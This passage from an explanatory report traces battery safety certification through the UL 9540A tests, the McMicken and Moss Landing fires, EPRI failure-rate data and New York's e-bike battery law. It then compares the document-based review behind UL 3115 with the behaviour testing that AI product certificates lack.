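Suppose a burning module releases 3 cubic metres of gas that can explode at concentrations above 8 per cent. In a container with 60 cubic metres of free space, gas from one module reaches about 5 per cent, too little to explode. If the fire spreads to a second module, the concentration reaches about 10 per cent and the gas can explode. An engineer could respond with a bigger fan, a barrier between the modules or panels that let the pressure out. Given only a "pass", the engineer would not know how big the fan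 had to be. However, a buyer who hears only that a battery "has UL 9540A" knows that someone tested it but not what the test found.

UL revised the method often. The fifth edition, in April 2025, gave clearer criteria for judging whether runaway had spread from cell to cell and added tests for other kinds of battery, such as sodium-ion, according to the trade site Energy-Storage.News. But in all five editions, the test started with the failure of a cell.

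### The explosion at McMicken

The McMicken battery site in Surprise, Arizona, which belonged to the utility Arizona Public Service (APS), could deliver 2 megawatts for an hour. EPRI gives its age as 2.1 years when it exploded in April 2019, so it went into service in about March 2017. That was about eight months before the first edition of UL 9540A, so the design could not have gone through that test beforehand. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, says in *Battery Energy Storage System Cascading Thermal Runaway* (2021) that the risks were not well known when the system was commissioned and that the design did not address them.

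The first report of a suspected fire came at 17:48 on 19 April, and the explosion followed at about 20:04, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Arizona battery fire's lessons can be learned by industry*. Before the explosion, firefighters consulted the contractor and other experts, then opened a door to find the source of the smoke. A few minutes later, a jet of flame shot an estimated 75 feet out of the doorway. Claims Journal's *Report on Electric Storage Explosion Highlights Danger of a Growing Technology* (2020) says four firefighters went to hospital, two with traumatic brain injuries.

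APS hired the consultancy DNV GL to combine the work of several investigators into one report, and published it in July 2020. DNV GL concluded that abnormal deposits of lithium metal had probably caused one cell to fail. Utility Dive lists the other factors it found:

- There were no thermal barriers between the cells.
- The fire suppression system could not stop thermal runaway.
- Flammable gas built up in the container.
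- Planning and coordination with emergency responders were inadequate.

LG Chem, which had supplied the batteries, rejected the explanation of the first failure. It cited a report it had obtained from the engineering firm Exponent and said the evidence ruled out lithium deposits as the cause. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that LG Chem also objected to DNV GL's methods in comments to Arizona regulators. Both companies had a stake in the explanation, because DNV GL's client owned the site and LG Chem had a product to defend. The physical evidence was also poor, because the runaway had severely damaged every module in one rack.

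The disagreement did not matter much for the safety of later systems, because barriers, ventilation and a plan for opening the door would help regardless of what made the first cell fail. Nearby racks were mostly intact, which suggests that a single rack gave off enough gas to blow up the container.

In recommendations reproduced by BEST Magazine, DNV GL called for standards to address cascading thermal runaway directly, not just mention it in an annex. It is hard to tell how much the codes changed because of McMicken. NFPA 855 came out about eight months after the explosion, but its first draft dated from 2017. The first edition called UL 9540A "large-scale fire testing", and the 2023 edition changed the term to "fire and explosion testing". UL's researchers also studied the problem on a larger scale. *UL 9540A Installation Level Tests with Outdoor Lithium-ion Energy Storage System Mockups*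 (Barowy, Klieger and colleagues, 2021) reported on fires and gas explosions in mock outdoor containers.

The explosion did change how the American industry saw the risk. Until McMicken, the industry regarded battery fires as a South Korean problem, according to EPRI Journal. There had already been a wave of fires in South Korea, where the number of installed systems rose from 30 in 2013 to 947 in 2018. The country had 27 of the 30 incidents that EPRI recorded worldwide in 2018 and 2019. NERC normally keeps the companies in its reports anonymous, but APS asked to be named so that others would find the full investigation sooner.

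### What EPRI records and how it assigns causes

EPRI started a public list of battery energy storage system (BESS) failures in 2021 in response to the South Korean fires and McMicken. The *BESS Failure Incident Database* covers batteries on the grid and at commercial sites, but not in homes. It includes incidents in which a fault in the system or one of its components increased the risk to safety, such as a fire that starts in the battery, but not a wildfire that reaches it. For each incident, EPRI records the location, the system's size, battery type and age, and what the system was doing at the time.

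Most incidents on EPRI's list come from news reports and company statements, as in AI incident databases. According to EPRI (2024), no American jurisdiction required owners to report incidents in 2024, and legal barriers often kept the findings of even thorough investigations private. For that study, EPRI worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the battery analytics company TWAICE to find out why systems failed. They had enough information to classify only 26 of the 81 incidents then on the list.

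They classified each incident by the stage at which things went wrong (design, manufacturing, assembly and construction, or operation) and by the part that failed. The parts were grouped into the cells and modules, the controls, and the "balance of system", which means everything else, including cables, cooling and fire suppression.

For example, EPRI counted the September 2022 fire at Elkhorn, a battery site in Moss Landing, California, both as an assembly failure in the balance of system and as a design failure in the controls. *Elkhorn Battery Energy Storage System Fire of September 20, 2022* (Grant, Hough and Petrakis, 2023) reports that someone had installed a vent shield badly and dislodged a valve, which let rain into the container. The water caused electrical arcing, which led to thermal runaway. Alarms had warned of an insulation fault two days earlier, but the control system did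 not escalate them properly to the operator.

Assembly and construction were the most common cause overall, and EPRI traced only three of the 26 incidents to the cells themselves. The second result depends on how EPRI classified seven South Korean incidents. It counted them as failures of the controls because operators had charged the batteries beyond the recommended limits, but it concedes that defective cells might also explain such fires. If they explain all seven, cells account for ten of the 26 incidents, which is still fewer than half. Manufacturing defects may also be undercounted, since a fire tends to destroy the evidence.

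The same fault can recur before others learn of it. In 2023, three failures in New York and Idaho came from one enclosure design that let in water. The Idaho failure happened in October, more than two months after the last New York incident that EPRI lists for that year.

A laboratory test of a design can't find a leaking pipe at a particular site. According to EPRI, Clean Energy Associates, a consultancy that inspects battery factories, found fire-suppression defects in 26 per cent of the units it checked. Energy-Storage.News' *Growing need for BESS quality control, risk management strategies* reports that the insurer kWh Analytics was pressing for better quality control. Insurers can make such checks a condition of cover, as fire insurers once did with UL's label, and AI insurers could do the same.

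### Burning a whole container

EPRI's findings exposed a weakness in UL 9540A. The test started with a cell failing, which is very rare. ACP cites estimates of one in 10 million to one in 40 million, and one large manufacturer has reported one in a billion. Water or leaking coolant can instead cause arcing across many cells at once, which none of the first five editions of UL 9540A covered. Some products that had done well in UL 9540A tests still caught fire, and ACP calls this the main reason for the new large-scale fire test.

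In the new test, the laboratory sets fire to a complete container, for example with a propane burner, and lets most of its combustible contents burn, so the test doesn't depend on guessing how a fire begins. The laboratory places other containers around it at the smallest spacing the manufacturer recommends and measures whether they get hot enough to go into thermal runaway. An engineer then works out whether the result would still hold in the winds expected at the site. The manufacturer Sungrow said that in a test of its small stackable units, the surfaces inside the adjacent units stayed at 21°C, below the 154°C at which the cells would start to vent gas (Energy-Storage.News, *Battery storage fire safety*).

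The Canadian Standards Association published the first version of the large-scale test in late 2024, without a consensus ballot. The procedure was two pages long. The 2026 edition of NFPA 855 made a large-scale test mandatory, and UL added a 30-page procedure to the sixth edition of UL 9540A in March 2026. Most lithium systems no longer need the unit-level test, but home batteries and systems that rely on active protection to stop runaway from spreading still do. UL Solutions continues to offer tests to both the fifth and sixth editions, so buyers have to ask which edition a report used.

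ACP's members have to pay for these expensive tests, but ACP complains that UL's procedure collects too little data. Only temperature readings are required, so a laboratory doesn't have to measure smoke and toxic gas, which NFPA 855 requires developers to describe, or the heat that would reach a nearby transformer. Firefighting can also do damage that temperature readings don't show. *Global BESS failure rates declined 99% between 2018 and 2025* (Bonner, 2026) reports that NextEra Energy agreed in October 2026 to suspend two battery sites on Long Island because a fire suppression agent used in 2023 might have contaminated water.

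### Moss Landing, January 2025

The larger battery plant next to Elkhorn at Moss Landing, owned by the power company Vistra, caught fire on 16 January 2025. A module ignited in a building that held a 300-megawatt system, and the authorities ordered an evacuation, according to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025). Firefighters let the fire burn itself out. According to EPRI's *Failure Event* page, 80 per cent of the batteries burned. The system could store 1,200 megawatt-hours, 600 times as much as McMicken.

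Vistra's batteries stood together in the turbine hall of an old power station, an arrangement that Bonner says no other battery site has. When batteries are in separate outdoor containers, the gaps between them can stop a fire from spreading. Vistra's system had been running for only about four years, but the director of GridLab, a nonprofit that advises policymakers, told S&P Global that the design was outdated.

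The Canadian version of the large-scale test came out before the Moss Landing fire, which is sometimes given as the reason for the test. The draft of NFPA 855 that made the test mandatory appeared in February 2025, only a month after the fire. The test also does nothing for batteries already in service unless someone re-examines them. EPRI now recommends that owners review and retrofit early systems.

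Investigators have learned much less from Moss Landing than from McMicken. In April 2026, fifteen months after the fire, Vistra said the cause was still unknown, according to Batteries International's *'Too costly' to repair part of California BESS after Moss Landing fire* (2026). The public report on the Elkhorn fire took less than eight months, but only one container burned there.

### How far the failure rate fell

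EPRI divides the number of incidents in a year by all the capacity installed up to the end of that year. Its 2024 study put the fall between 2018 and 2023 at 97 per cent:

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 16 | 15 |
| Installed capacity (gigawatts) | 1.7 | 65 |
| Incidents per gigawatt | 9.2 | 0.23 |

Nearly all of the fall in the failure rate came from growth in battery capacity, which rose about 37-fold while the number of incidents hardly changed. The incident counts come from EPRI's chart, and the 2018 rate comes from Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage failure incident rate dropped 97% between 2018 and 2023*. Dividing the 16 incidents in 2018 by that year's rate of 9.2 per gigawatt gives a capacity of about 1.7 gigawatts. The later capacity, 65 gigawatts, comes from EPRI Journal (2024).

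EPRI has since switched to gigawatt-hours, which measure how much energy the batteries store, and puts the fall at 99 per cent by 2025. SEIA (2026), the American solar industry's trade association, gives a rate of 0.03 fires per gigawatt-hour for 2025, compared with more than one in 2018. Bonner reports that the world installed over 450 gigawatt-hours in 2025. At SEIA's rate, that new capacity alone would account for about 14 fires, so the total number of incidents had probably not fallen much by then, if at all.

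A lower rate still means less risk for people living near any one battery site, even if fire departments overall get as many calls as before. The drop also partly reflects where the count starts. All 16 incidents in 2018 were in South Korea, during an unusually bad outbreak. The list has only four incidents worldwide for 2020, then 11 for 2021 and 15 for 2022.

Missing reports could bias the rate in either direction. EPRI says many incidents before 2018 and 2019 never reached the news, which would make the true fall larger. It may also miss recent incidents that only local media covered in languages other than English, which would make it smaller. Its count for 2022 rose from 12 to 15 after it published the chart, so figures for the latest years may still rise. But missing reports can't explain the whole fall. At the 2018 rate, 65 gigawatts would have produced about 600 incidents in 2023.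 Even if EPRI had found every incident in 2018 but only one in ten in 2023, the rate would have fallen by 75 per cent.

Better designs and installation probably explain part of the fall in the failure rate. Of the failures where EPRI knew the system's age, 72 per cent happened during construction, commissioning or the first two years of operation. A fast-growing fleet contains many new systems, which should push the failure rate up, but the rate fell. EPRI's October 2026 analysis also found that recently built systems fail less often than early ones did when they were new.

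Battery failures also seem to have become less harmful to people. EcoPortal's *Nuevo informe del EPRI desmitifica el peligro de incendios* (2026) reports that, of the 150 incidents in that analysis, 18 involved an explosion and 93 per cent caused no injuries or deaths. Bonner reports no injuries from battery failures in the United States since McMicken. The failure rate does not reflect property losses, because it counts McMicken and Moss Landing as one incident each, regardless of size. The 16 systems that failed in 2018 had a combined capacity of about 125 megawatt-hours. Even if only half of Vistra's Moss Landing system had burned, the burned half would have had almost five times that capacity.

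It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from UL 9540A or NFPA 855. South Korean operators had been charging batteries too far, which they could stop doing without any new test. Manufacturers also moved from walk-in containers assembled on site to units assembled in a factory. EPRI's public table does not list which standards a system met or which edition of UL 9540A the laboratory used, so nobody can use it to compare failure rates of tested and untested designs.

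## E-bike fires in New York and the limits of certifying new products, 2020–2026

The McMicken battery went into service before UL had published a test for it. UL did have requirements for e-bikes and their batteries before deaths from lithium-ion battery fires rose in New York City. UL 2849 covers an e-bike's electrical system, and the edition that the CPSC cites dates from 2020, according to a letter to the city from UL's standards body, ULSE (2025). UL 2271, which covers the battery alone, is older, since UL borrowed from it for its hoverboard requirements, UL 2272. The city's fire department (FDNY) counted no deaths from lithium-ion battery fires in 2019 or 2020, and at least 44 from 2021 to November 2026.

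FDNY's figures start with 30 fires in 2019. A testable standard for the battery already existed by then, and UL 2849 followed within two years. But the city did not make either standard binding until September 2023, roughly four years after the first fires counted.

### Why riders bought uncertified batteries

New York State legalized e-bikes in 2020, just as the pandemic was making delivery apps popular (Lebowitz, *'Everyone Should Be Furious'*, 2026). The apps treat delivery workers as independent contractors, so the workers usually have to supply their own equipment (Streetsblog NYC, *The Ire This Time*, 2025). Fire Commissioner Robert Tucker told the City Council in March 2025 that the lower price of uncertified batteries made them more attractive to buyers (citymeetings.nyc, *FDNY's efforts to combat e-bike fires and lithium-ion battery issues*, 2025). A worker who recharges several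 times a day also wears batteries out quickly, and so would pay the extra cost of a certified battery with each replacement.

In the 1920s, an electrical contractor needed UL's label because two inspectors would look for it. Nobody was inspecting a delivery worker's battery, and much of the danger fell on neighbours who had no say in the purchase. FDNY has said, without giving a percentage, that many of the batteries on the market do not meet safety standards (Khalifeh 2026, *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze*).

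### What Local Law 39 required

New York City Council (2023) passed the bill that became Local Law 39 on 2 March 2023, and the mayor signed it on 20 March. From 16 September, anyone selling, leasing or renting out these products in the city had to make sure that an accredited laboratory had certified them:

- e-bikes to UL 2849
- electric scooters and similar devices to UL 2272
- batteries to UL 2271

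The laboratory's name or logo had to appear on the product, its packaging or its documents, so that shop inspectors from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) could check the certification. The penalty was up to $1,000 per model, according to DCWP's *City Reminds Retailers and Consumers to Only Purchase Certified Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2023).

A companion bill restricted the assembly and sale of batteries made from used cells. Another required the FDNY to report on these fires every year for five years.

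Local Law 39 applied to devices already in use only if someone resold them or rented them out. The law firm Cozen O'Connor pointed out to apartment boards in *New Law Curtails Sale or Lease of Certain Lithium Ion Devices* (2023) that people could keep using uncertified devices. A delivery worker could legally charge an uncertified battery at home for as long as it lasted.

### Fires, injuries and deaths, 2019–2026

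The figures below for 2019 to 2022, and the number of injuries in 2024, come from FDNY's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rule* (2025). The 2023 figures come from FDNY's *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2024), the numbers of fires and deaths in 2024 from an FDNY announcement in January 2025 (FDNY, 2025), and the 2025 totals from Khalifeh. The last two rows come mainly from Hanssen, Webb and Shwe's interview with Daniel Flynn, FDNY's first deputy commissioner, in *FDNY grapples with lithium-ion danger, EMS shortages and a building collapse* (2026).

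| Period | Deaths | Injuries | Fires investigated | In buildings | Outside buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 13 | 30 | – | – |
| 2020 | 0 | 23 | 44 | – | – |
| 2021 | 4 | 79 | 104 | – | – |
| 2022 | 6 | 147 | 219 | – | – |
| 2023 | 18 | 150 | 268 | 178 | 90 |
| 2024 | 6 | 99 | 277 | 144 | 133 |
| 2025 | 1 | 51 | 292 | – | – |
| 2025, to about 20 November | 1 | – | 256 | 149 | 107 |
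| 2026, to about 20 November | 9 | 70 (to 6 November) | 423 | 161 | 262 |

FDNY later raised its 2024 total from 277 to 279, which does not change the trend. More importantly, the count covers batteries in "powered mobility devices and other products", so some of these fires did not involve e-bikes or scooters.

Officials have given several different totals for 2026:

| Date | Who gave the count | Fires | Injuries | Deaths |
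|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August | FDNY | 282 | 55 | 1 |
| 28 October | Mayor's office | 401 | 74 | 6 |
| 6 November | City Council | 406 | 70 | 9 |
| About 20 November | FDNY | 423 | – | 9 |

The August figures come from *FDNY data shows lithium-ion battery fires on track to surpass last year's* (Wuthmann, 2026). EconoTimes' *New York City Battery Fires Reach 406 as Council Sets Safety Hearing* (2026) reports both the mayor's count and the Council's announcement, and notes that neither office explained the difference. The difference may be partly because some of the injured later died.

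The Council compared its 406 fires with 241 in the same period of 2025, a rise of 68 per cent. FDNY's later figures give a similar rise of 65 per cent. Lebowitz reported a rise of only 41 per cent for the first three quarters of the year, which is hard to reconcile with the others. If fires occurred at an even pace between FDNY's 2025 totals for mid-July and early November, there were about 205 by the end of that September. A 41 per cent rise would mean about 290 by the same point in 2026. But FDNY had already counted 282 by 22 August, so there would have been almost no fires from then until the end of September, then more than 100 in October. The lower figure probably comes from a narrower set of records.

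The Council's total of nine deaths is easier to reconcile. Five people had died by mid-October, and four members of one family died on 28 October, when an e-bike battery started a fire on the 11th floor of a Bronx apartment building and the bike blocked the way out. The total did not include the six people who died in a house fire in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, on 5 November. Firefighters found a lithium-ion battery there, but investigators had not yet established the cause.

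At its hearing on 20 November, the Council still used the total of nine deaths. BKReader's *NYC Council Seeks Answers as Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Increase*, published nine days later, also gives nine deaths for the year, but it reports that investigators had determined that a battery caused the Sunset Park fire. The two claims cannot both be right, because if a battery did cause that fire, the total is at least 15, which would make 2026 the second-worst year on record after 2023.

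### Did deaths fall because of the law?

Deaths from e-bike fires in New York fell from a peak of 18 in 2023 to one in 2025, but the rest of the record gives little support to the idea that certification caused the decline. ULSE, UL's standards body, says its standards are helping to make the city safer. It cites these figures and says the city wrote the standards into law after the peak, though it also mentions enforcement and public education.

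A law that keeps dangerous batteries off the market should reduce deaths by reducing fires. But fires rose by 9 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and they didn't slow down when the law took effect. DCWP counted 170 fires in 2023 up to 8 September, or 4.7 a week, and the yearly total implies about six a week for the rest of the year.

FDNY credited safer habits, citing a rise in fires outside buildings from 90 in 2023 to 133 in 2024 as a sign that people were storing and charging their devices outdoors. Fires inside buildings fell by 34 over the same period, which is consistent with that explanation. But 59 per cent of the 2023 fires began when the battery was not charging, according to city figures that Lebowitz cites. A retired FDNY official who had supervised its battery task force told her that the department was already tracking fires in garbage trucks in 2023, so some of the extra outdoor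 fires may have come from discarded batteries.

Moving batteries outdoors cannot explain the low death toll in 2025. If indoor fires made up the same share of all fires for the whole year as they did up to November, there were about 170 of them, only slightly fewer than the 178 in 2023. Yet deaths fell from 18 to one over the same period. Either indoor fires became much less deadly or the city was lucky.

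Both are likely. Keeping bikes away from exits would save lives even if the number of fires stayed the same, and FDNY's campaigns told people to keep their way out clear. The only person killed in 2025 was a 76-year-old woman who was trapped in a pizzeria bathroom when a device outside the door caught fire. In a ULSE survey, 49 per cent of e-bike owners who charge at home admitted to blocking an exit. Deaths from all other kinds of fire also fell, from 86 in 2023 to 72 in 2024, so part of the improvement was unrelated to batteries.

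Annual death counts depend partly on luck because a single fire can kill several people. The Bronx fire accounts for four of the nine deaths in FDNY's count for 2026. Injuries are a steadier measure, and they fell from 150 in 2023 to 99 in 2024 and 51 in 2025. The improvement up to 2025 was therefore probably real, even if the drop to one death exaggerated it.

The reversal in 2026 further weakens the claim for the standards. FireRescue1's *FDNY reports NYC's first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026* (2026) did not appear until late July, so for more than half the year the record looked even better than in 2025. By 6 November nine people had died, although the law and the standards had not changed.

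Flynn attributed much of the rise in fires to better reporting and careless disposal. The figures partly support him, because fires outside buildings rose by 155 and fires inside by only 12. Garbage trucks had 87 battery fires by mid-October, too few to account for the whole outdoor increase even if there had been none the year before. Better reporting also can't explain the deaths, since the department is unlikely to have overlooked fatal fires in 2025.

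ULSE attributes the continuing fires to uncertified batteries. Its October 2025 letter cites FDNY's yearly table as evidence, but the table does not separate certified batteries from uncertified ones. The first edition of the annual report that the Council required does not separate them either. It breaks fires down by borough and by whether they were in a building.

There is still a good case that the problem would be worse without the law. Battery fires more than doubled in 2021 and again in 2022, then rose by 22 per cent in 2023, 3 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025. The law can't have caused the 2023 slowdown, because most of it came before the law took effect. But without the law, shops could have kept openly selling the cheapest batteries in 2024 and 2025, and those batteries would be wearing out now. UL 2849 also requires plastic parts to stop burning within a set time, which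 should slow any fire that starts.

JOCO, which supplies certified e-bikes to delivery riders, told FDNY that it had had no fires in nearly five years, in a comment posted on the page for FDNY's *Uncertified Storage Batteries for Powered Mobility Devices* (2025). JOCO stands to gain from a crackdown on cheaper rivals, and certification may not be the only reason for its record, since its riders don't charge the batteries in their apartments. Still, the record is what one would expect if certified batteries are much safer. The law has probably prevented some fires, but nobody has the data to say how many. To estimate that, FDNY would first have to record the age and certification of each battery that burned.

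### How long old batteries stay in use

A ban on sales reduces a hazard only as fast as people replace the products they already own. Suppose riders in a city use 100,000 uncertified batteries, each of which lasts four years, and bought a quarter of them in each of the past four years. Suppose also that one in 1,000 batteries less than two years old catches fire each year, and five in 1,000 older ones do. The newer half then causes 50 fires a year and the older half 250, for a total of 300.

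Now the city bans the sale of uncertified batteries. The table assumes, generously, that certified batteries never catch fire. In the last two columns, 30 per cent of replacements are still uncertified because riders buy them online, second-hand or rebuilt.

| Year after the ban | Uncertified batteries, all sellers comply | Fires | Uncertified batteries, 30 per cent leakage | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
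| Before | 100,000 | 300 | 100,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 75,000 | 275 | 82,500 | 283 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 250 | 65,000 | 265 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 125 | 47,500 | 178 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 90 |

After two years of perfect compliance, half the uncertified batteries are gone, but fires have fallen by only a sixth because the remaining batteries are the old ones. If compliance is imperfect, fires level off at 90 a year. A rule on sales also does not cover other products people already have, including AI models they have downloaded.

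Fires fall every year in this example, but in New York they rose. Turnover can explain why the law was slow to work, but the rise must have had some additional cause, such as more e-bikes, illegal sales, fuller reporting or a surge of buying shortly before the ban. Streetsblog NYC reports that most batteries bought in 2020 and 2021 were reaching the end of their useful lives in 2023. On that timetable, batteries sold just before the ban would have worn out by 2026. Adrian Kombe, whose company is developing a device to detect failing batteries, told Lebowitz that this explained the latest increase.

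If he is right, fires from batteries sold before the ban should become rare by about 2028. If the total keeps rising after that, the likely sources are illegally sold batteries, rebuilt ones and aging certified ones. Certification covers a battery's condition when it leaves the factory, and even a certified battery can catch fire after years of hard use or when a garbage truck crushes it.

Repairs are another problem, because a battery with replacement cells is no longer the product the laboratory tested. In August 2025, firefighters found about 100 batteries burning in the basement of a house in Queens, where someone had apparently been running a makeshift repair shop. A similar fire broke out in the Bronx a week later.

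### Shops, websites and laboratories

By about September 2025, two years after the law took effect, DCWP had carried out more than 850 shop inspections and issued more than 315 violations, according to Streetsblog NYC. That is about 37 violations per 100 inspections. In August and September 2026, it inspected more than 200 shops and found 136 violations, according to FireRescue1's *NYC e-bike shop sweep finds 136 violations amid deadly battery fires* (2026). That is at most 68 per 100. The higher rate does not prove that compliance got worse, because inspectors may have picked the most suspicious shops, and the violations included illegally fast e-bikes and missing safety notices as well as uncertified batteries.

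FDNY's own task force made 467 inspections in 2023 and 585 in 2024, and it can issue criminal summonses to people who rebuild batteries illegally. The Council passed two laws in 2024 that let the city padlock a shop that repeatedly sells uncertified devices, according to New York City Council's *Strengthened Regulations Now Allow City to Shut Down Repeat Violators*. The city had closed three retailers this way by 2025.

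Online sellers are harder to police than shops, which the city can padlock. By the same date, DCWP had sent online sellers 65 cease-and-desist letters and more than 60 violations. New York also has no control over the border, and a rider can buy a battery outside the city and bring it home.

The city's definition of an accredited laboratory is another weak point. Baruch Herzfeld, who runs a battery-swapping company, complained in a comment on DCWP's *Safety Standards for Powered Bicycles, PMDs and Batteries* that the word "accredited" was too vague. DCWP's rules accept three kinds of credentials, which ULSE says are not equally strict:

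| Credential | What it covers | Factory checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Whether a laboratory can produce reliable test data | None |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Whether a certifier is competent, consistent and impartial | Required, but they vary |
| OSHA recognition | Both of the above, under federal oversight | Two to four factory visits a year |

Under the weakest option, a maker could submit a good sample, get a genuine test report and then switch to cheaper cells, and no one would visit the factory to check. ULSE wanted the city to favour laboratories that OSHA recognizes. Its sister company UL Solutions is one of them, so ULSE has a commercial interest in the change, but there is good reason for factory inspections, which UL has relied on since the 1920s.

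### Trade-ins, confiscation and the federal bill

The city has also tried to replace the batteries people already own. In 2025 eligible food delivery workers could exchange an uncertified e-bike or scooter for a certified e-bike with a spare battery. A 2023 law required a trade-in programme, but the city ran it for only one year, according to the Council's account in *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety* (The Riverdale Press, 2026).

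Another option is battery swapping, where riders exchange an empty battery for a charged one at a public cabinet, so they don't need to charge at home. In a six-month pilot in 2024, 118 delivery workers made more than 12,000 swaps, and their home charging fell by 35 per cent. But ULSE expects the next 25 locations to start opening in 2027, and a city web page cited by EconoTimes gives the date as 2028. The Council also tried to make delivery apps provide safe equipment, but the bill it passed lets them fund trade-ins or subsidize memberships instead. Streetsblog NYC says the largest apps were already doing this.

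In August 2025 FDNY proposed the most direct remedy, a ban on possessing, using or charging an uncertified battery. The department would have treated any battery without a laboratory's mark as uncertified unless the owner could show otherwise. It would have destroyed confiscated batteries promptly and compensated the owner if the case failed. ULSE supported the ban.

The proposal had serious problems. One commenter asked whether officers would stop cyclists to look for a label, and the text contained no answer. The proposal relied on a section of city law whose definition of "powered mobility device" excludes e-bikes, so it might not have covered the batteries that had caused much of the concern. It would also have taken equipment from low-paid workers without giving them a replacement. FDNY's page for the rule now lists it as withdrawn.

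City officials have meanwhile been waiting for Congress. The Setting Consumer Standards for Lithium-Ion Batteries Act (S.389 and H.R.973) would make safety standards for these devices mandatory nationwide. In January 2025, FDNY was already praising a "soon-to-be" national ban on unregulated sales, according to Gothamist's *FDNY reports 67% drop in lithium-ion battery deaths in 2024* (2025). In 2026 ULSE was still urging the Senate to vote. The firefighters' union was calling for mandatory federal rules in November, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Fire fighters' union pushes battery safety rules after deadly NYC fires* (2026), and Flynn told Hanssen and colleagues later that month that he thought such rules were close.

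A federal law could stop uncertified batteries at the border, which the city cannot do, but people would still use the ones they had already bought. If Congress banned imports of uncertified batteries in early 2027 and batteries lasted four years, the last ones imported before the ban would not wear out until 2031.

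## The first safety certificates for AI products, 2023–2026

UL Solutions issued its first certificates for products containing AI in March 2026. Two months later, its chief scientist said the company was doing this work entirely by reviewing documents. By contrast, before a hoverboard can carry UL's mark, a laboratory overcharges it, crushes it and drops it on concrete.

The requirements behind those certificates are called UL 3115. Three other schemes have a similar purpose. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. CertifAIEd, a programme of the engineers' association IEEE, applies ethical criteria. European committees are writing technical standards to support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, and the first is EN 18286.

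| Scheme | What it covers | What the assessor looks at | Does the assessor test behaviour? | How long a certificate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3115 | One AI-enabled product | The maker's documents | No, as of May 2026 | It applies to one version and one use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Policies, roles and processes | No | Normally three years |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Adherence to ethical criteria | Transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Unclear | Unclear |
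| EN 18286 | An AI provider's quality management | Procedures and records | No | Up to four or five years under the AI Act |

There is also AIUC-1, a standard with links to insurers, and some proposals would have governments license private firms to verify AI developers.

### UL 3115, from outline to first certificates

UL Solutions published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025 and announced the certification service three days later. UL 3115 is an outline of investigation, so UL Solutions, which sells the certificates, wrote the requirements itself without a ballot. According to the launch announcement, assessments would cover robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. A product that meets the requirements can carry the UL mark.

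The outline applies to many kinds of product alongside their existing standards, so an oven with an AI controller would still have to pass the usual tests for ovens. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* explains that assessors judge a product against its intended use and the risks that go with it. They also look at how the maker collects data, keeps records, manages updates and provides for human oversight.

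The first two certificates came on 12 March 2026, 132 days after the outline. UL Solutions (2026) awarded one to Qcells for an AI agent in its energy management system for data centres. The agent forecasts power generation, grid conditions and demand, coordinates the equipment on site and advises human operators. The other went to Omniconn for Platform 4.0, which connects a building's devices so that software can monitor them, predict problems and run some controls automatically.

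UL's announcements describe no accident behind either certificate, but mention demand from customers who want to show that their products are safe. With acetylene lamps and hoverboards, UL began its work after explosions and fires. Starting earlier should be an advantage, since requirements that exist before injuries occur can prevent some of them. But UL's engineers also had no collection of failed products to learn from, so they had less evidence about which of the nine qualities would matter most.

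### Certifying a product from its documents

Robert Slone, UL Solutions' chief scientist, described the service in the company's interview *Building Trust in AI* (2026). Customers submit documents showing how they built their systems, and UL Solutions assesses the systems "entirely through document review", without physical testing. The company does not appear to have announced any change since.

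Later in the same interview, Slone said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier answer about document review. He may have meant that UL's reviewers study the results of tests the customer ran, or he may have been explaining evidence-based evaluation in general. The earlier answer is the better guide to what UL does, because it is more specific and described UL's current services. It probably applies to the March certificates too, although the announcement said that UL's assessments had "confirmed" the robustness and reliability of both systems.

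A document review can find real faults. Suppose a maker states that an operator can override its building controller within five seconds, and submits the results of 50 successful trials. A reviewer might notice that every trial used a working network, or that no operator is on duty at night. But the reviewer can't disconnect the network and try the override, and has to trust that the trials happened as described.

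UL has had reason not to rely on a maker's own tests since at least the early 1920s, when its inspectors caught plants ignoring their own company's test methods. Ordinary certification includes laboratory tests and factory visits as well as a review of documents. For hoverboards, the first interval of the response delay ended when a laboratory could pass or fail a board. Under UL 3115, UL Solutions passes or fails a set of documents, so that interval had arguably not ended for AI products by May 2026.

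Slone said that a certificate shows only that one version of a product met the requirements at one time and for one use, and that UL's role was not to declare AI safe in a broad sense. He also stressed surveillance and recertification. These limits are sensible, but they make the certificate short-lived in practice, because once the maker updates the software, the customer may be running a version that UL has never reviewed.

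He counted it a big advantage that UL can update an outline quickly, and UL 2272 shows how useful that can be. But speed in rewriting the text solves only part of the problem:

- A new requirement affects existing certificates only when the certifier sets a deadline. Toaster makers had almost five years to add a second shut-off.
- UL has to find out what to add. It bought about six hoverboards and took them apart, whereas documents that a customer has prepared are unlikely to reveal a fault that the customer has not thought of.
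- UL can relax an outline as easily as it can tighten one, and outsiders have no vote on either.

An outline that UL revises every few months would still be better than a standard that stays the same for five years, but UL would need to examine the systems themselves to get the full benefit.

### Auditing the organisation

An auditor who certifies a company to ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether it has suitable policies, roles and processes for AI and whether it follows them. Under the general ISO rules for such audits, a certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits in between. The auditor does not run the company's AI, so a company can hold a valid certificate while one of its products behaves badly, as long as it has a working process for finding and correcting the problem.

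A certificate for the organisation doesn't go out of date with each software release, because a company that updates its software every week can keep the same rules for approving updates for years. But a buyer learns very little from the certificate about any particular product.

UL Solutions presents UL 3115 as the complement to this because it covers a specific product. But as long as UL reviews only documents, the difference is smaller than it sounds. Much of what UL checks, such as record-keeping, accountability and control of updates, would also be checked in an audit of the whole company.

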